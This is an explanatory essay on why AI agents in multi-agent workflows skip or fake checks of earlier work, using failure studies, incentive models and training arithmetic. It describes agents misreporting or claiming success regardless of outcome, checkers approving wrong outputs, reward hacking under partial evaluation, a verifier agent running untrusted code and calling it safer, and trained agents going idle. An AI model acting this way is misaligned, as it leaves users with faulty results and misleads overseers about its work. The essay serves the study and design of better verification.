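# Incentives to check earlier work in multi-agent AI workflows

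## How a multi-agent workflow works and where checks fit

In a multi-agent AI workflow, several AI agents (language models that use tools in a loop) share one job, and each works from what the others have produced. Developers and operators mostly reward these agents for finishing, while checking an earlier output takes time and uses tokens, the units of text that AI companies bill for. An error that nobody catches usually harms someone else, the person who relies on the result.

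Some of these teams are now very large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a run in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had 1,000 agents write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One lead agent divided the problem among 999 helpers. They finished in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them, so agents and software checked the mathematics along the way.

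### One job from request to delivery

Most multi-agent workflows have a hierarchy. An orchestrator divides the job, assigns the parts and assembles the results. Each worker carries out its assigned step and reports back.

Suppose a company asks for a report on where to open a second warehouse, and the orchestrator splits the job into five steps. One worker collects rents in the candidate cities and another collects shipping rates. A third combines the two into a table of yearly costs, a fourth compares that table with what the company spends now, and a fifth writes the recommendation. If the first worker records a monthly rent as a yearly one, the cost table is wrong, the comparison favours the wrong city, and the fifth worker writes a fluent recommendation for that city. The last three workers may have followed their instructions exactly.

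*How we built our multi-agent research system* describes Anthropic's Research product. A lead agent plans the research and starts several subagents, which search the web separately and send back findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs more. A citation agent then matches the claims to their sources before the user gets the result.

Agents mostly pass each other summaries. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026), an agent reads more than 2,000 tokens of a customer's order history and passes on the 50 to 100 that matter. This saves the receiving agent a lot of reading, but anyone who wants to check the summary has to reread the full history. Important details often disappear after several such handoffs, according to Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026).

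Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with defined inputs and outputs, and less well when they work as peers. A program that calls a tool normally takes the returned value as given. The arrangement in which agents work best together therefore also makes it easy for one agent to accept another's report without checking it.

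### Where a check can happen

Verification means finding out whether an earlier output is right, rather than accepting a report that it is. For example, verifying the message "rents collected and confirmed" means opening the listings and comparing the figures. The checker is the agent, program or person that does this.

In the warehouse job, the worker that collected the rents has the first chance to check them. It already has the listings, so checking its own work takes little extra effort. But an agent that misread a listing once may well misread it again. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, argues that self-checks improve when the agent looks at its work in a different form. The coding tool Cursor, for instance, writes the code for a screen, runs it, takes a screenshot and inspects the picture.

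The next agent, which builds the cost table, could also notice that one city's rent is a twelfth of its neighbours'. But its assignment is to build a table, and unless somebody has told it to question its inputs, a finished table with a wrong number in it satisfies the assignment.

An operator can instead add a separate checker. Anthropic recommends a subagent that only tests other agents' output, because it needs just the output and the criteria, not the history of the work. In the same guide, Anthropic calls the main failure of this approach the "early victory problem", in which the checker runs one or two tests, sees them pass and declares success. Vague instructions make this worse, and Anthropic warns that a checker told only to see whether the output is good will approve whatever it receives.

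The orchestrator can also check results as it assembles them, and Anthropic reports that more capable orchestrators increasingly do so without a separate checker. How well this catches errors depends largely on whether the orchestrator compares the reports or only joins them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) divided the error rate of multi-agent systems by that of a single agent on the same tasks, and found that designs with some verification mechanism contained errors better than designs that only concatenated independent outputs. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as orchestrators, gives credit for comparing helpers' outputs with one another instead of trusting one blindly.

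Comparison does not help if the orchestrator believes the wrong agent. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a case in which one agent annotated a program file and tested it safely by parsing the code without running it. A second agent, assigned to verify the work, ran the untrusted code, which happened to be harmless, and presented this as the stronger test. The orchestrator accepted the second agent's account, although the record contradicted that agent's claim of safety.

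After the work is assembled, a final grader scores it and often decides what reward the agents receive. In the Fermat run, agents checked their proofs with Lean, a language in which a computer tests every step, and a grader then checked what they submitted to the shared repository. A warehouse report has no equivalent of Lean, so its grader has to judge prose and figures and will miss some errors.

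Any mistake the grader misses reaches the user, who is in a poor position to find it. *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for multi-agent systems, reports that about 75% of failures in its tests were silent, meaning that the system raised no error and returned something plausible.

At any of these points, the check can be advice, which the next agent is free to ignore, or a gate, which blocks the work until it passes the check. Meiklejohn considers the gate the strongest arrangement for that reason.

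Checks can also repeat, for two reasons. Re-checking is ordinary verification of a new output, as when a checker rejects the rent figures and someone has to check the worker's corrections. Redundant verification is checking the same, unchanged output more than once, whether by one checker or several. It may catch errors the first check missed, or it may only add work. Agents can do too much of either kind. *MULTILOOP* (2026), a study of systems that search for information, lists an orchestration failure in which agents fall into verification loops instead of giving the final answer.

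### How often checking goes missing or wrong

The standard count of such failures comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), in which Mert Cemri and colleagues built a catalogue called MAST. Annotators read more than 150 traces (full logs of runs) from five frameworks for building agent teams and named the problems they saw, without starting from a list of expected failures. Three annotators then independently labelled the same small sets of traces. Their agreement was low at first, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). After they rewrote the definitions, kappa on fresh traces was 0.92 and then 0.84, an average of 0.88.

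A language model did most of the labelling after that. Given the definitions and some worked examples, it agreed with the human annotators at a kappa of 0.77. It also missed about a quarter of the failures that people had marked, and roughly one in six of the labels it did assign was wrong. The latest version of the study, from October 2025, covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks and sorts failures into 14 modes. Three of the modes make up the category of task verification:

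| Failure mode | Share of all failure labels |
|---|---|
| Ending the job too early | 6.2% |
| No check, or an incomplete one | 8.2% |
| A check that approved a wrong output | 9.1% |
| Task verification in total | 23.5% |

The table's percentages are shares of labels, and one run can carry several labels, so the table does not mean that 23.5% of runs failed for lack of a check. Ending too early is only partly a checking problem, and excluding it lowers the share to 17.3%. Different figures circulate because an earlier version, based on about 200 traces, put the whole category at 21.3%.

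The study also includes a more direct test using ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company and already had a reviewer agent and a compiler. Adding a higher-level check raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6 percentage points, compared with 9.4 points from better descriptions of the agents' roles.

The study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and earlier systems, none newer than early 2025, so its percentages should not be applied to the models of late 2026. The same failure still occurs with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations and compared failed runs with successful ones. A check approved a wrong output in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B.

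Some of that gap follows from the definition, since a run that ends in a wrong answer is likely to include an agent approving something wrong. The successful runs are arguably more informative. For two of the three models, close to half of the successful runs contained a faulty check, which scoring only the final answer would miss.

A later catalogue, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer after several rounds of discussion. It adds to the list agents that agree too soon and agents that ignore corrections. In the second case, the check worked but the workflow did not use its result. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) argue that no fixed list fits every system, because failures depend on each system's roles and subject matter. They derived separate lists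 for six domains, and any two lists shared on average only 14% of their entries. One of their examples of a failure that recurs within a system is a checker that approves its solver's work without properly examining it.

None of these catalogues establishes why an agent failed to check. The agent may have lacked the ability or the information, or it may have been able to check but had no incentive to.

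### What an incentive is for a model

An incentive here is anything that makes one behaviour more common than another. This definition doesn't require a model to want anything. For an agent in a workflow, an incentive can come from training, the running system or the operator's budget.

Training is the first influence on whether an agent checks earlier work. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that preceded a high score. If the score depends only on the final outcome, a model that skips its checks and succeeds by luck receives the same reinforcement as one that works carefully and gets the same result.

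Once the system is running, operators keep the models, prompts and workflow designs that score well and drop the rest. They can automate this process. Cemri and colleagues, for example, work with a program that repeatedly rewrites an agent system's code and chooses which variants to develop by their past performance. Which designs are kept depends on what the score measures. The model that graded Anthropic's research system assessed factual accuracy and whether citations supported the claims, both of which favour checking. It also assessed whether the agents had used their tools a reasonable number of times, and rechecking a source adds to that number. For agents that change stored data over many turns, Anthropic had more success judging the final state than judging each turn. This sensibly allows for different routes to a good result, but it gives no credit for checking itself.

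The budget limits how much work agents can do, including checking, and operators have reason to keep it tight. Anthropic found that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and its later guide puts the figure at 3 to 10 times that of a single agent on equivalent tasks. Operators can save tokens by lowering the effort setting, which governs how much a model thinks, how many tokens it uses and how many tool calls it makes. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* suggests low effort for high-volume work such as fast subagents, and warns that the model is then more likely to stop before the job is done. It does not measure checking separately, but a check consists largely of tool calls and thinking, so lower effort probably means less checking.

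These pressures can conflict. For example, training may have made a model thorough, but an operator may then run it at an effort level that limits how thorough it can be.

### A worked example

The warehouse report can carry the arithmetic from here on, with these figures:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the report | *n* | 5 |
| Chance that a step is wrong | *p* | 5% |
| Cost of one check | *c* | $0.20 |
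| Detection rate: share of errors that a check catches | *d* | 80% |
| Cost to the user of a report with any error | *L* | $40 |
| Chance that the grader notices a remaining error | *g* | 50% |
| Value of acceptance to the agent | *R* | $5 |

The numbers are illustrative, but the price of a check is realistic. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so $0.20 pays for reading 15,000 tokens and writing 2,000. That is enough to compare a worker's report with a few of its sources, but far too little to redo the research.

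The $5 expresses the agent's reward in dollars so that it can be compared with the costs, but nobody pays the model. The $0.20 likewise counts against the agent, as it would under a penalty for using tokens. We assume at first that steps go wrong independently, that a check never flags a correct output, and that fixing a caught error costs nothing extra. The grader decides only the reward and does not repair the report, so the user bears the $40 whether or not the grader notices the error.

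Without checks, the chance that all five steps are right is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%. The other 22.6% of reports contain at least one error, which costs the user $9.05 per report, averaged over all reports. The grader notices half of the faulty reports and so rejects 11.3% of the total, but the agent still collects an average of $4.43 out of a possible $5. Whether a $0.20 check is worth buying therefore depends on whether its price is compared with the user's loss or the agent's.

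## When a check is worth its cost, and to whom

A check pays for itself when the loss it prevents, averaged over every time someone runs it, exceeds its price. That average is the chance *p* that the output is wrong, times the chance *d* that the check catches the error, times the loss *L* that the error would have caused. The break-even rule is to check when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *c* is the cost of the check. For the user of the warehouse report, checking one step is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $40 = $1.60, eight times the price of $0.20.

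The agent has much less at stake. An error costs it the $5 reward, and only in the half of cases where the grader notices. The same check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 × $5 = $0.10 to the agent, which would have to pay $0.20 for it. Training and selection on this reward therefore favour agents that skip a check the user would want. The same conflict exists for any check that costs between $0.10 and $1.60. (The rule treats *p* as fixed, although errors may become rarer when agents expect checks, which in turn makes checks less worthwhile.)

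### How the rest of the report changes the value

Checking the rents is worth $1.60 only if the other four steps are right. The user loses $40 whether the report contains one error or three, so correcting the rents saves nothing if the shipping rates are also wrong. If nobody checks the other steps, all four are right 81% of the time, so checking the rents is worth $1.30. If somebody checks them all, it is worth $1.54. Checking all five steps cuts the share of faulty reports from 22.6% to 4.9%, which saves the user $7.09 per report at a cost of $1.00. The agent would gain $0.44 from the same $1.00 of checking.

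Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a similar correction for agents working in a chain. They multiply the value of checking an input by the chance that the agent using it adds no error of its own. If agents add many errors, even a perfect check of their inputs is worth little. By the same reasoning, a better check is worth buying only if its extra cost is less than the value of the extra errors it catches. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% is worth $0.30 per check to the user but less than $0.02 to the agent. Anand and Singh tested their formulas mainly on simulations built from the same assumptions, so the tests confirm little beyond the algebra.

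Paying for a check is also wasteful when no result would change the agent's action, as *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves. Suppose that relying on a wrong rent figure would cost the user $1,000, while leaving that city out of the comparison would cost $5. If the figure passes the check, the chance of error falls from 5% to about 1%, but the expected loss from relying on it is still about $10. The user should leave the city out whatever the check finds, and so should not buy the check.

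### Repairs and false alarms

So far, fixing an error has cost nothing and the checker has never flagged a correct output. Let *r* be the cost of redoing a step and *f* the share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly flags. If every flag leads to a redo, the check is worth running when

*p* × *d* × (*L* − *r*) − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *r* > *c*

Suppose a redo costs $1 and the checker flags 10% of correct outputs. Caught errors are then worth $1.56 per check to the user, and false alarms cost about $0.10. The net benefit of about $1.46 is still far above the price of the check.

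An agent that pays for its own redos would lose money by running the check even if the check were free. Catching an error saves the agent an expected $2.50 in reward, but the redo costs $1. Catching errors is therefore worth $0.06 per check, less than the $0.10 that false alarms cost. If a redo cost more than $2.50, the agent would be better off not finding the error.

False alarms matter more as errors become rarer. At a 5% error rate, about 30% of the flags in this example are right. At 1%, only 7% are, and the check is worth $0.21 to the user, barely more than its price. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that check citations, similarly finds that language models are worth using as checkers only in a narrow range of settings, mainly where errors are common or where a person reviews the flags.

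### What would make the agent check

The following table uses the simple rule again, which leaves out repairs and false alarms. It gives the value at which each quantity, changed on its own, would reverse a decision.

| Quantity | Value now | Agent starts checking | User stops wanting the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error, *p* | 5% | above 10% | below 0.625% |
| Detection rate, *d* | 80% | impossible (needs over 100%) | below 10% |
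| Cost of a check, *c* | $0.20 | below $0.10 | above $1.60 |
| Chance the grader notices, *g* | 50% | only breaks even at 100% | no effect |
| Agent's reward, *R* | $5 | above $10 | no effect |
| User's loss, *L* | $40 | no effect | below $5 |

The agent's calculation does not include the user's loss, so the agent would skip the check even if a wrong report cost the user $4,000. A perfect grader alone would not make the agent check either, but a combination of smaller changes can. For example, if the grader notices 80% of errors and the reward is $7, the check is worth $0.22 to the agent.

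*R* depends on the difference in pay between acceptance and rejection, so a $5 penalty for a rejected report works as well as $5 more for an accepted one. Sharing the reward lowers a check's value to the worker that runs it, to $0.02 if the five workers split the $5 equally.

### Why stronger pay for finishing can mean less checking

Raising the reward for acceptance above $10 works in this example only because the grader notices half of the errors, which indirectly rewards checking. If the grader noticed none, no reward for acceptance would be large enough, and raising it could make matters worse.

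The economic theory behind this comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which considers an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, teachers may put more effort into the basic skills the tests cover and less into curiosity and creative thinking. A factory that pays by the piece may get more pieces, but of lower quality.

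In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker adds effort to each task until the pay for a little more only just makes up for the extra burden. When effort on one task makes effort on the other harder, for example because both draw on the same working day, a higher rate for the measured task leads the worker to put less effort into the unmeasured one. If the worker can shift effort freely between the two, any bonus for the measured task leaves no effort for the other. And if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts so seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are frequent and easy to measure. A bonus for speed would lead contractors to work with less care and attention to detail.

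Where both tasks receive some effort and the employer can measure the first one exactly, the best rate of pay for it is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. *C*₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ is the amount by which effort on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further effort on that same task. The best rate falls below *B*₁ when the tasks compete (*C*₁₂ is positive), and the employer should pay more when they help each other (*C*₁₂ is negative).

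The sign of *C*₁₂ probably differs between workflows. An agent writing code often has to run tests to get the program working, so a reward for finishing encourages at least some checks. But the worker that builds the warehouse cost table can finish without reopening any listings, so the same reward may not encourage it to check them.

### Which assumptions hold for trained agents

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the multitask result to AI early on, using the example of a self-driving car. Designers can reasonably reward the car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but rewarding it for accommodating other drivers is hard.

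Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a version for trained agents. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several aspects of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. A parameter between 0 and 1 describes how far the agent's behaviour follows the score rather than what its designer wants. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into the aspects the evaluation leaves out. Suppose two aspects are equally important, only one is scored, and quality grows as the square root of effort. The best split is 50–50. If the score weight equals the scored aspect's true importance, the agent puts 80% of its effort into that aspect when the parameter is 0.5, and 99% when it is 0.9.

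The competition between tasks also applies to AI agents when tokens are limited or using them reduces reward. An agent that rereads listings then has fewer tokens left for building the table. Without a limit or penalty, checking need not compete with finishing.

The personal cost of effort applies less well to AI agents. Human workers bear it because they get tired or would rather do other things. In this model, agents bear it because developers penalise tokens or operators limit them, so developers and operators can also remove it. If an operator exempted checks from the token penalty, the check in the simple example would be worth running, although the agent would gain only $0.10.

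Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage has no direct equivalent in training. A fixed wage depends on people doing some work without a bonus and dividing that work as the employer asks. Reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward, so an agent that received the same reward for everything would learn nothing from it. The closest equivalent is probably to limit training on task completion and rely on the model's existing tendency to follow instructions, including instructions to check.

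The economic model also assumes that workers know their contract and choose the best response to it. Wang and Huang need only the weaker assumption that an agent behaves *as if* it were maximising some mixture of the score and the designer's aims. This is plausible for strong, repeated incentives but less certain for small ones, since a $0.10 advantage is hard to learn from rewards that jump between $0 and $5. Their result also does not apply where the evaluation covers every aspect of quality, which they consider possible in formal verification but unrealistic for AI in general.

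### Delegating with and without a check

An orchestrator has a further option, which is to do the step itself. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this choice for a human worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and check the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task, and may fail at it. The worker's net gain from checking is

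chance the AI is wrong × detection rate × (stake × chance the redo succeeds − cost of the redo) − cost of checking

The worker's stake is what it gains from success plus what it loses from failure. The break-even rule with a repair cost applies, except that the worker also chooses how hard to check, and each extra unit of effort finds fewer errors than the last.

Huang and colleagues prove that a worker's best choice is always to do the task by hand, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check the result, and never a mixture of these. Workers who are quick at the task but poor at checking do it by hand. Slower workers who are poor at checking delegate without a check. Workers who are good enough at checking delegate the task and check the result. Because a mixture is never best, a small change in a worker's ability can cause an abrupt change in behaviour.

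The worker's and the institution's interests differ because the institution has more to lose from a failure and bears only part of the worker's effort. In the paper's illustrative figures, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The stake is 14 for the worker and 26 for the institution, which gives the worker's effort 30% of the weight the worker does. If doing the task by hand takes 2.5 in effort, unchecked delegation saves the worker 2.5 and gives up 1.4 in expected success, for a net gain of 1.1. The institution saves only 0.75 and gives up 2.6, for a net loss of 1.85.

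In the model, a better AI system can lower the quality of some workers' output. Workers who are fast but poor at checking can stop doing the task by hand because the AI has improved, even though they are still more accurate than it is.

Huang and colleagues also consider rewarding workers 0.2 for each unit of checking effort, which costs the worker 1. More workers then check, and AI makes the work worse over a smaller range of abilities. For the worker in the example above, the minimum skill at which checking is worthwhile falls by a fifth. In the warehouse job, a payment of just over $0.10 per check would change the agent's decision and give the user $1.60 of protection. However, the operator must be able to observe the check, and the rewarded effort may still find nothing.

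Huang and colleagues use one clinician's X-ray readings to show how real data could supply the model's figures, not to test the theory. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every label in 44.7% of 38 cases. With the AI's output, the clinician did so in 39.5% and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 36.8%. In the model's terms, the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. The model assumes that a checker never rejects a correct answer, and Huang and colleagues excluded the cases in which the clinician appeared to do so.

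### Whether agents respond to a promised bonus

An operator can see what an agent reports, but not always how carefully it worked. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models this as hidden effort and finds that a bonus can increase effort only if it depends on verified success. If the agent can collect the bonus just by claiming success, it does best to report success whatever happened, and the bonus gives it no reason to put in more effort.

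The bonus must also be larger when verification catches fewer false claims. The minimum bonus is the cost of the extra effort divided by the product of the chance that verification catches a false claim and the improvement in the success rate. For one check in the warehouse report, that is $0.20 / (0.5 × 0.04) = $10, the same threshold as in the table above. If verification caught only 10% of false claims, the minimum would be $50.

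Su tested these ideas in a simulation and on real language models. In the simulation, a bonus for unverified claims left the true success rate at about 55%, almost the same as with no bonus. A contract with a verified bonus raised it to 63%. But the simulated agents choose their effort by a formula that Su wrote, so these results show that the theory is consistent, not how language models behave.

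The experiment with real models used 60 tasks with answers that a program could check, such as finding a time that was free in several calendars. Su ran every task under four conditions, for a total of 240 runs. Half of the runs used a neutral prompt, and half warned the agent that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". Within each half, Su ran each task once with a small model that had one attempt and a limited thinking budget, and once with a system that allocated more resources. The system sent higher-value tasks to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget, and every task had an outside check and one retry with feedback if it failed.

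The prompt's wording had no detectable effect on the success rate. With the small model, the rate was 90% under the neutral prompt and 87% under the persuasive one (p = 0.62, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the wording had no effect). With the extra resources, the rate was 100% under both prompts. On the calendar tasks, the hardest of the four types, the extra resources raised success from 60% to 100% under the neutral prompt, while the overall cost per task rose 4.8 times.

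The experiment was small, and only the 15 calendar tasks left any room for improvement. Under the neutral prompt, the gain from 60% to 100% was six tasks, each run once per condition. The 4.8 figure assumes that the stronger model costs four times as much per token; token use rose by only a third. The extra resources combined a better model, more thinking, an outside check and a retry, so the result cannot show how much the check contributed. By Su's own measure, value per unit of cost fell from 6.64 to 1.62. The extra spending would have paid for itself only if the small model had succeeded less than about 21% of the time.

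*I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the finding on wording. Offering models tips or threatening them had no meaningful effect on their overall performance on difficult academic benchmarks, though results on individual questions sometimes changed a lot, and unpredictably. Both studies measured correct answers, not whether agents checked earlier work. An explicit instruction to reopen the listings and compare the rents could therefore still make a difference, because it changes the task itself, which a promised bonus does not.

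## How rewards for finishing train agents to skip checks

Training changes the model itself, unlike a bonus promised in a prompt. Over thousands of runs, a small difference in reward can make checking more or less common, even if it is too small to matter in any single run. Whether checking increases or decreases depends partly on credit assignment, the rule that divides a final reward among the agents and steps that led to it.

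### How a check earns credit

Reinforcement learning on outcomes usually has the model attempt the same task several times. A grader scores each run, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score to get the run's advantage. The algorithm then makes everything the model wrote in an above-average run more likely, and everything in a below-average run less likely. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes using an objective of this kind to train an open model for the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm of this type. In its basic form, all turns of a run share one advantage, as *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) points out, so a useful check and a wasted search in the same run get the same credit.

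In this example, the model makes eight runs as the worker that collects the rents, and the other four steps are right. In four of the runs, it checks the rents by reopening the listings. An accepted run scores 1 and a rejected run scores 0. The grader accepts 97.5% of runs without the check and 99.5% of runs with it, so it accepts all eight in about 89% of such groups. Every score then equals the average, and the model learns nothing about checking. If the grader rejects just one run, an unchecked one, the average is 0.875, so that run has an advantage of −0.875 and the other seven have +0.125 each. Training then reinforces the three accepted runs that skipped the check as much as the four that ran it.

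Averaged over many groups, the check still raises the chance of reward by 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 2 percentage points. The gain falls to 1.6 points if the other steps can go wrong and nobody checks them. Training on outcomes alone would therefore only weakly favour the check.

A small charge for tokens reverses this. The check costs $0.20 and acceptance is worth $5, so checking lowers the reward by 0.04. In the 89% of groups where the grader accepts everything, runs with the check score 0.96 and the rest score 1, so training on each of these groups makes checking less likely. Checking helps only in the few groups with a failure, and any penalty above 0.02 outweighs that benefit.

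Some algorithms also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can lower that threshold a lot. If all eight runs pass and checking lowers a run's score by only 0.001, the division gives the checking runs an advantage of −1 and the others +1. In this simplified group, almost any penalty trains the agent to skip the check. Real runs differ in length for reasons unrelated to checking, which would weaken this effect.

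### What length penalties do to re-checking

*Leash* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured how a length penalty affects re-checking. The researchers trained two small models on mathematics problems, scoring +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtracted a penalty for length beyond a target. The penalty grew while the average answer exceeded the target and shrank once it no longer did. In the smaller model, the frequency of words such as "recheck", "double-check" and "wait" fell from 9.38 to 3.62. Answers shrank by about the same proportion, from 16,900 tokens to 6,200, so the penalty seems to have cut re-checking along with everything else. Counting such words is only a rough measure of checking.

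Much of the re-checking that the models stopped doing was apparently unnecessary. The smaller model's average accuracy on mathematics rose by 0.8 points. The larger model's fell by 1.0 point with a target of 12,000 tokens, but by 5.5 points with a target of 8,000.

Kimi Team used a gentler method, enforcing a token budget only in alternating phases of training and only on problems that the model already solved often enough. Output fell by 25–30% with little effect on performance, and the model repeated verifications much less often. The rule protects checks on hard problems, but a problem counts as easy whenever the model scores well on it. The grader accepts 89% of warehouse reports, so the budget might well apply to them, even though 22.6% contain an error.

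*Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) goes further and penalises reflection directly, by an amount that depends on the problem's complexity. All three methods concern a model re-checking its own reasoning. This work does not test whether a model trained this way also checks other agents' outputs less, although the same pressure to use fewer tokens would apply.

### When outcome rewards strengthen checking

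By the same arithmetic, checking raises the expected reward when errors are frequent and the grader is strict. If the rents were wrong 30% of the time and the grader caught 90% of errors, the check would raise the chance of reward by 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 21.6 points, far more than the 4 points lost by checking. Agents would also learn this faster, because the grader would reject at least one run in 77% of the groups of eight, compared with 11% before. Checks that lose less reward also help, as long as the algorithm does not magnify small penalties.

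*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for correctly judging whether a whole solution was right also became better at finding the first wrong step. On records of agents at work, accuracy at finding that step rose by 5.4 and 4.5 points for two models that reason at length, and by 2.5 points for one that does not. The gains were larger in mathematics, where judging an answer usually requires checking each line. An agent may instead fail because it left something out or gathered too little evidence, so the final result is weaker evidence about any particular step.

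These models' only job was checking, and their reward depended on doing it well. By contrast, a worker that builds a cost table can skip the check and still have its output pass. Even for a dedicated checker, a reward for correct verdicts alone does not distinguish investigation from guessing, as *VeriCUA* (2026) notes.

### Why one agent in a pair stops contributing

When several agents share a final reward, each receives the same learning signal even if it contributed little or did harm, according to *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026). Few methods address this. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, covers 52 core methods for reasoning and agentic tasks but only four for multi-agent systems. Agents usually report the result of a check in a message, such as "this rent is monthly, not yearly". In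 *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) found only one work, out of 84 collected, that explicitly estimates how much an individual message contributed.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a pair of agents trained with a shared reward. They used ReMA, an existing framework in which a planning agent gives instructions and a reasoning agent carries them out. Both are the same model with different prompts. The agents take turns until the planner ends the discussion, and training spreads the final reward evenly over the turns.

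After training, the reasoning agent often returned blank replies or copied the planner. In one example, the task was to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner noticed that L appears twice but missed the second E, and calculated 2,520. The reasoning agent sent a blank reply instead of checking the work. The planner then ended the discussion, and the reasoning agent submitted 2,520 instead of the correct answer, 1,260.

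Zhang and colleagues trace this behaviour to a divisor in the training objective. To stop longer runs from dominating, the objective divides the learning signal from each turn by the number of turns in the run:

update from a turn = signal from that turn / number of turns

Suppose two runs start from the same point and both succeed, but one takes four turns and the other takes six because an agent asked for a second look at the listings. If the signal per turn is equal, each turn of the shorter run gets an update 1.5 times as large, even though the reward contains no penalty for length. In general, each turn of the shorter run gets the larger update unless the longer run's signal is stronger by at least the ratio of their lengths.

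The theorem holds, but it explains less than Zhang and colleagues claim. They write that shorter failed runs are penalised less than longer ones, but their formula implies the opposite, because a shorter run's smaller divisor enlarges penalties as well as rewards. If short and long runs succeed equally often, the two effects cancel on average. The divisor therefore amplifies whatever advantage or disadvantage short runs already have. In the first 20 steps of training, runs with blank or copied replies did have fewer turns, which is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. The experiments are better evidence that the divisor matters.

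### Measuring influence and rewarding a restart

Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one agent's turn and recording how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents contributed substantially. During training with ReMA, the reasoning agent's influence eventually dropped almost to zero while the planner's grew, and accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Revised prompts that told the reasoning agent never to give trivial replies raised accuracy to 75.6%, but that agent still had less influence than before training.

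The proposed remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the divisor and adds a reward for influence during training. To measure a turn's influence, the algorithm compares the probability of the next turn with and without that turn in the history. A single comparison could depend on how the turn happened to be worded, so the algorithm averages the result over turns from other runs that express nearly the same idea.

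Influence is a questionable basis for rewarding checks. A confident but wrong message can strongly influence later steps, while a check that confirms a correct figure may not change them. In the warehouse job, 96% of checks find no error. A reward for influence would probably give these little credit and favour the other 4%, although an agent cannot know beforehand which checks will find an error.

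Dr. MAMR also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier replies and start again. The algorithm rewards this by removing those replies from the history and recalculating the probability of the final answer:

| Final answer | Removing the earlier replies makes it | Reward for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Right | more likely | +1 |
| Right | less likely | −1 |
| Wrong | less likely | +1 |
| Wrong | more likely | −1 |

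A restart earns a reward when the discarded work was leading the model away from a right answer or towards a wrong one. The base model rarely restarted on its own, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty reasoning followed by a restart. The influence and restart signals each had a tenth of the outcome signal's weight.

This comes close to rewarding an agent for noticing bad earlier work, but the agent discards only its own replies and can earn the reward without checking anything against a source.

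The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models of three sizes and seven mathematics benchmarks. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Model size (parameters) | Single agent | ReMA | Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

Under ReMA, two agents did worse than one trained alone. Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the remedy from the 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on four of the benchmarks. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points when they put the divisor back, by 6.4 when they dropped the influence reward, and by 2.8 when they dropped restarts, so the divisor is only part of the problem. These differences are less precise than they look because two of the benchmarks are very small. On one, the fall from 20% to 13.3% is a difference of two questions.

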